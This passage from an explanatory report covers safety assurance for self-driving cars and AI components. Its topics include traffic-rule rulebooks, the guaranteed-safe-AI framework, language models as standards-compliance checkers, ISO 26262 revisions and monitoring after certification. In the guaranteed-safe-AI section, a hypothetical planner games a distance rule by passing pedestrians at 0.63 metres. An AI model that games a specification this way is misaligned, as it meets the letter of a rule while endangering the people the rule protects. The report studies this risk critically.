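People also change their priorities with the situation. In one scenario that Chang and colleagues tested, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard ranking favoured changing lanes to keep more distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. With a separate ranking for each scenario, agreement with people rose to about 86%. The researchers appear to have chosen each ranking using the same human judgements they measured agreement against, so this doesn't show that a developer could have predicted the right ranking.

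These rankings assume that the outcome of each manoeuvre is known in advance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in AI systems that could do serious harm. They propose systems with three components:

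- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

One proposal for a self-driving car is to use a rulebook as the specification. The world model would cover the rest of the car, other road users, the road and the weather.

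"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Handwritten rules for a few safety properties are at level 3. At level 4, the rules are still written in logic but use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define, such as "pedestrian".

Standards could contribute a good deal at level 3. A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 supplies safety goals, and UN Regulation 157 supplies exact limits for cars that cut in. But the standards don't rank conflicting rules, define a pedestrian in terms of pixels or set an acceptable level of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to include society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation, whereas ISO 21448 leaves this choice to the developer. The standards also provide little of the world model, so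 a developer would have to find out, for instance, how often drivers speed up as they approach a junction.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that processes 20 images a second takes 72,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the proof is certain to hold for only about 93% of hours. To guarantee a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, ε would have to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The car could be much safer than the proof shows, because many errors in the model would cause no harm.

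Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This helps reviewers, who can challenge a written assumption about lorries more easily than one implicit in a million test images, but the written assumption may still be false.

Current rulebook testing is also far from proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider level 8 the minimum for strong guarantees. Chang and colleagues used a program that repeatedly adjusts a simulated scenario to find violations, which is roughly level 4. In ordinary scenarios without pedestrians, a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning broke at least one rule in 97% of runs. Its average violation score was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that most of the broken rules had low priority. Because the program was designed to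 find violations, these figures don't show how often violations would occur in normal driving.

A precise specification also creates a risk because, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn, a measure can stop being a good guide once a system optimises for it. A planner required to stay at least 0.625 metres from pedestrians might routinely pass them at 0.63 metres to save time, which would obey the rule but frighten people.

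### Language models as compliance checkers

Turning hundreds of clauses into checks by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. A wrong formula can look as precise as a right one, so someone should also run each formula on traces whose correct verdict is known.

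Chang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn Californian collision reports into test scenarios for a simulator. Each scenario took about 30 seconds and usually needed only minor corrections by a person. They produced 27 near-accident scenarios from the reports.

*ArgRE* (2026) describes a system that checks requirements written by language models. It first looks for invented content by comparing each requirement with passages from standards and technical documents. Software converts the texts into lists of numbers and measures their similarity. If no passage scores at least 0.60, the system flags the requirement for human review. This check can find a requirement with no basis in the documents, but it is unlikely to detect a change from "0.3 seconds" to "3 seconds", because the two sentences are almost identical.

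Next, a language model judges whether at least one requirement satisfies each applicable clause, for example in Part 3 of ISO 26262, and gives its reasons. The system reports the share of clauses covered. Suppose 90 of 100 clauses really are covered, and the model judges 90% of both the covered and the uncovered clauses correctly. It would report 82 as covered, including one that isn't. A reviewer who checks only the 18 flagged clauses would find nine real gaps and miss the tenth. Errors could be more common, as they were when language models rated hazards in the SAFARI tests.

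Ordinary software can check part of a language model's work. In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026), a model helps turn written requirements into event chains, which show what causes each event and how long each step may take. The workflow then checks for broken chains, missing safety reactions and steps that exceed their time limit. If a chain is correct, software can calculate its total time by simple addition. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) covers an earlier step, in which models retrieve relevant documents before proposing safety requirements.

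Models can also review the standards themselves. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) tests this on 488 Chinese documents. The model receives a complete standard and must check it for 25 kinds of defect, such as a clause that goes beyond the standard's stated scope. This is harder than answering a question about a particular clause, because the model must find the problem as well as judge it.

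People still have to approve the results. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) concludes that language models cannot yet replace human reviewers of assurance cases. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, report similar views from 12 interviews with industry professionals and researchers and a second round of six. The participants were open to AI tools but widely distrusted current ones, and they insisted on human involvement because a person has to be accountable. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but most of their organisations had no formal process for conforming to it. An automatic checker would be of limited use to a company that hasn't decided who must act on its findings.

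### Dated references and the third edition of ISO 26262

A dated reference to a standard, such as "ISO 26262-6:2018", means that edition only, while an undated one, such as "ISO 26262-6", means the latest edition, including any amendments. Dated references give developers a stable target but can preserve outdated requirements. An undated reference stays current, but in a supplier's contract it can change the supplier's obligations in the middle of a project. UN Regulation 157 cites the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, so its auditors will still need to know that edition after ISO publishes a new one, unless the regulation is amended.

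ISO is now preparing the third edition of ISO 26262. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety certification company UL, predicted a release in 2027. *Automotive Standards Update*, from the training firm Omnex, forecasts the formal draft in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028.

ISO's catalogue shows faster progress on some parts. ISO listed Part 1 (vocabulary) as a working draft when its comment period closed on 3 March 2026. It gives 14 October 2026 as the start of a 12-week ballot on the formal draft of Part 8 (supporting processes), a year earlier than Omnex expected, and the same start date for Part 10 (guidelines). *ISO/DIS 26262-2*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives Part 2 a formal draft number but marks it as planned.

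A ballot that starts on that date ends in early January 2027. A formal draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national members that vote, and a final draft then has to pass a second vote with the same threshold (ISO, 2026). Omnex allows about six months between the formal draft and publication, so Parts 8 and 10 could appear around the middle of 2027. But ISO may wait for the other parts, and Omnex reports that Part 6, on software, had attracted the most comments, about 300. Omnex also lists machine learning validation among the gaps the committees need to fill.

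The Part 8 draft's published scope still excludes nominal performance, so the third edition probably won't set a permitted miss rate for pedestrians. It also exempts systems that are already in production or under development when the new edition appears. If a manufacturer later alters a system already in production, it must decide which safety activities to repeat based on the change.

### Retraining and new operating areas

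A change to a trained component can invalidate some evidence and leave the rest usable:

| Change | Evidence the team can usually keep | Evidence the team must renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more images | Hazard analysis and safety goals | Test results and failure-free driving hours |
| A new city with the same network | Test results for the old area | Exposure ratings, scenarios and representative test data |
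| A new camera | Safety goals | Image requirements, distance calculations and test results |
| A new edition of the standard | Test results | The comparison of each requirement with the clauses |

Retraining can also make a model better on average but worse in particular cases. Suppose the old pedestrian detector missed 50 people in 1,000 test approaches and the new one misses 40. If both miss the same 25 people, the new detector finds 25 whom the old one missed but misses 15 whom the old one found. The team should examine those 15, because they could all be children or people in wheelchairs. The net improvement of 10 could also be due to chance, because it is less than twice its standard error, √(25 + 15) ≈ 6.3.

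The same requirement can be harder for the same component to meet in a new operating area. At a junction in a town where traffic travels at 50 km/h, checking for a six-second gap means seeing about 83 metres along the road. At a junction on a country road with traffic at 80 km/h, it means seeing about 133 metres. A detector that works reliably up to 100 metres would be adequate at the first junction but not the second.

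### Approving changes in advance

In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

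For a tumour detector, the plan might allow retraining with images from new scanners, provided the detector still finds at least 90% of cancers and wrongly flags no more than 5% of healthy people. Extending the detector to another organ would fall outside the plan. As with the stop sign network, the final test of each new version should use fresh images.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to approve each modified version themselves before release. A car maker could use the structure of an FDA plan to set its limits in advance, but it would still need any approval that vehicle law requires for an update.

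Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose "delta management", which would monitor autonomous robots continuously after certification. They define a certified region B, which contains the acceptable states of the system and the conditions of its certification tests. The distance between the system's current state S(t) and that region is

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B).

A distance of zero means the system is still within the certified region. If the distance exceeds an agreed margin, someone has to respond. Eide and Holt distinguish between changes in the model, its abilities, its performance at work and its environment. The response to any of the first three could be to restrict or suspend the robot.

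A changed environment needs a different response. Suppose a manufacturer certifies a warehouse robot for aisles with few people, and the warehouse later triples its staff. The robot may work exactly as before, but the original tests no longer reflect its operating conditions. Eide and Holt would require recertification or a revised operational design domain.

The proposal also bases a robot's permissions on its worst confirmed performance, since an average can hide a dangerous failure. A low score counts only after a second measurement or other evidence confirms it. Without this rule, a single false low score could prevent the robot from ever regaining its permissions. If sensor faults made 1% of measurements falsely low, the chance of at least one false result in 300 measurements would be 95%. Any confirmed failure that leads to recertification must be included in the new tests.

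The formula for Δ is less exact than it looks. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance directly, so operators would have to infer it from several indirect signals. They don't specify how to combine a change in lighting with a drop in task performance, and they offer no validated thresholds. They haven't tested the method on real or simulated robots, so its rates of false alarms and missed failures are unknown. The FDA's plans are more limited, but a manufacturer can already use one to get changes authorised.
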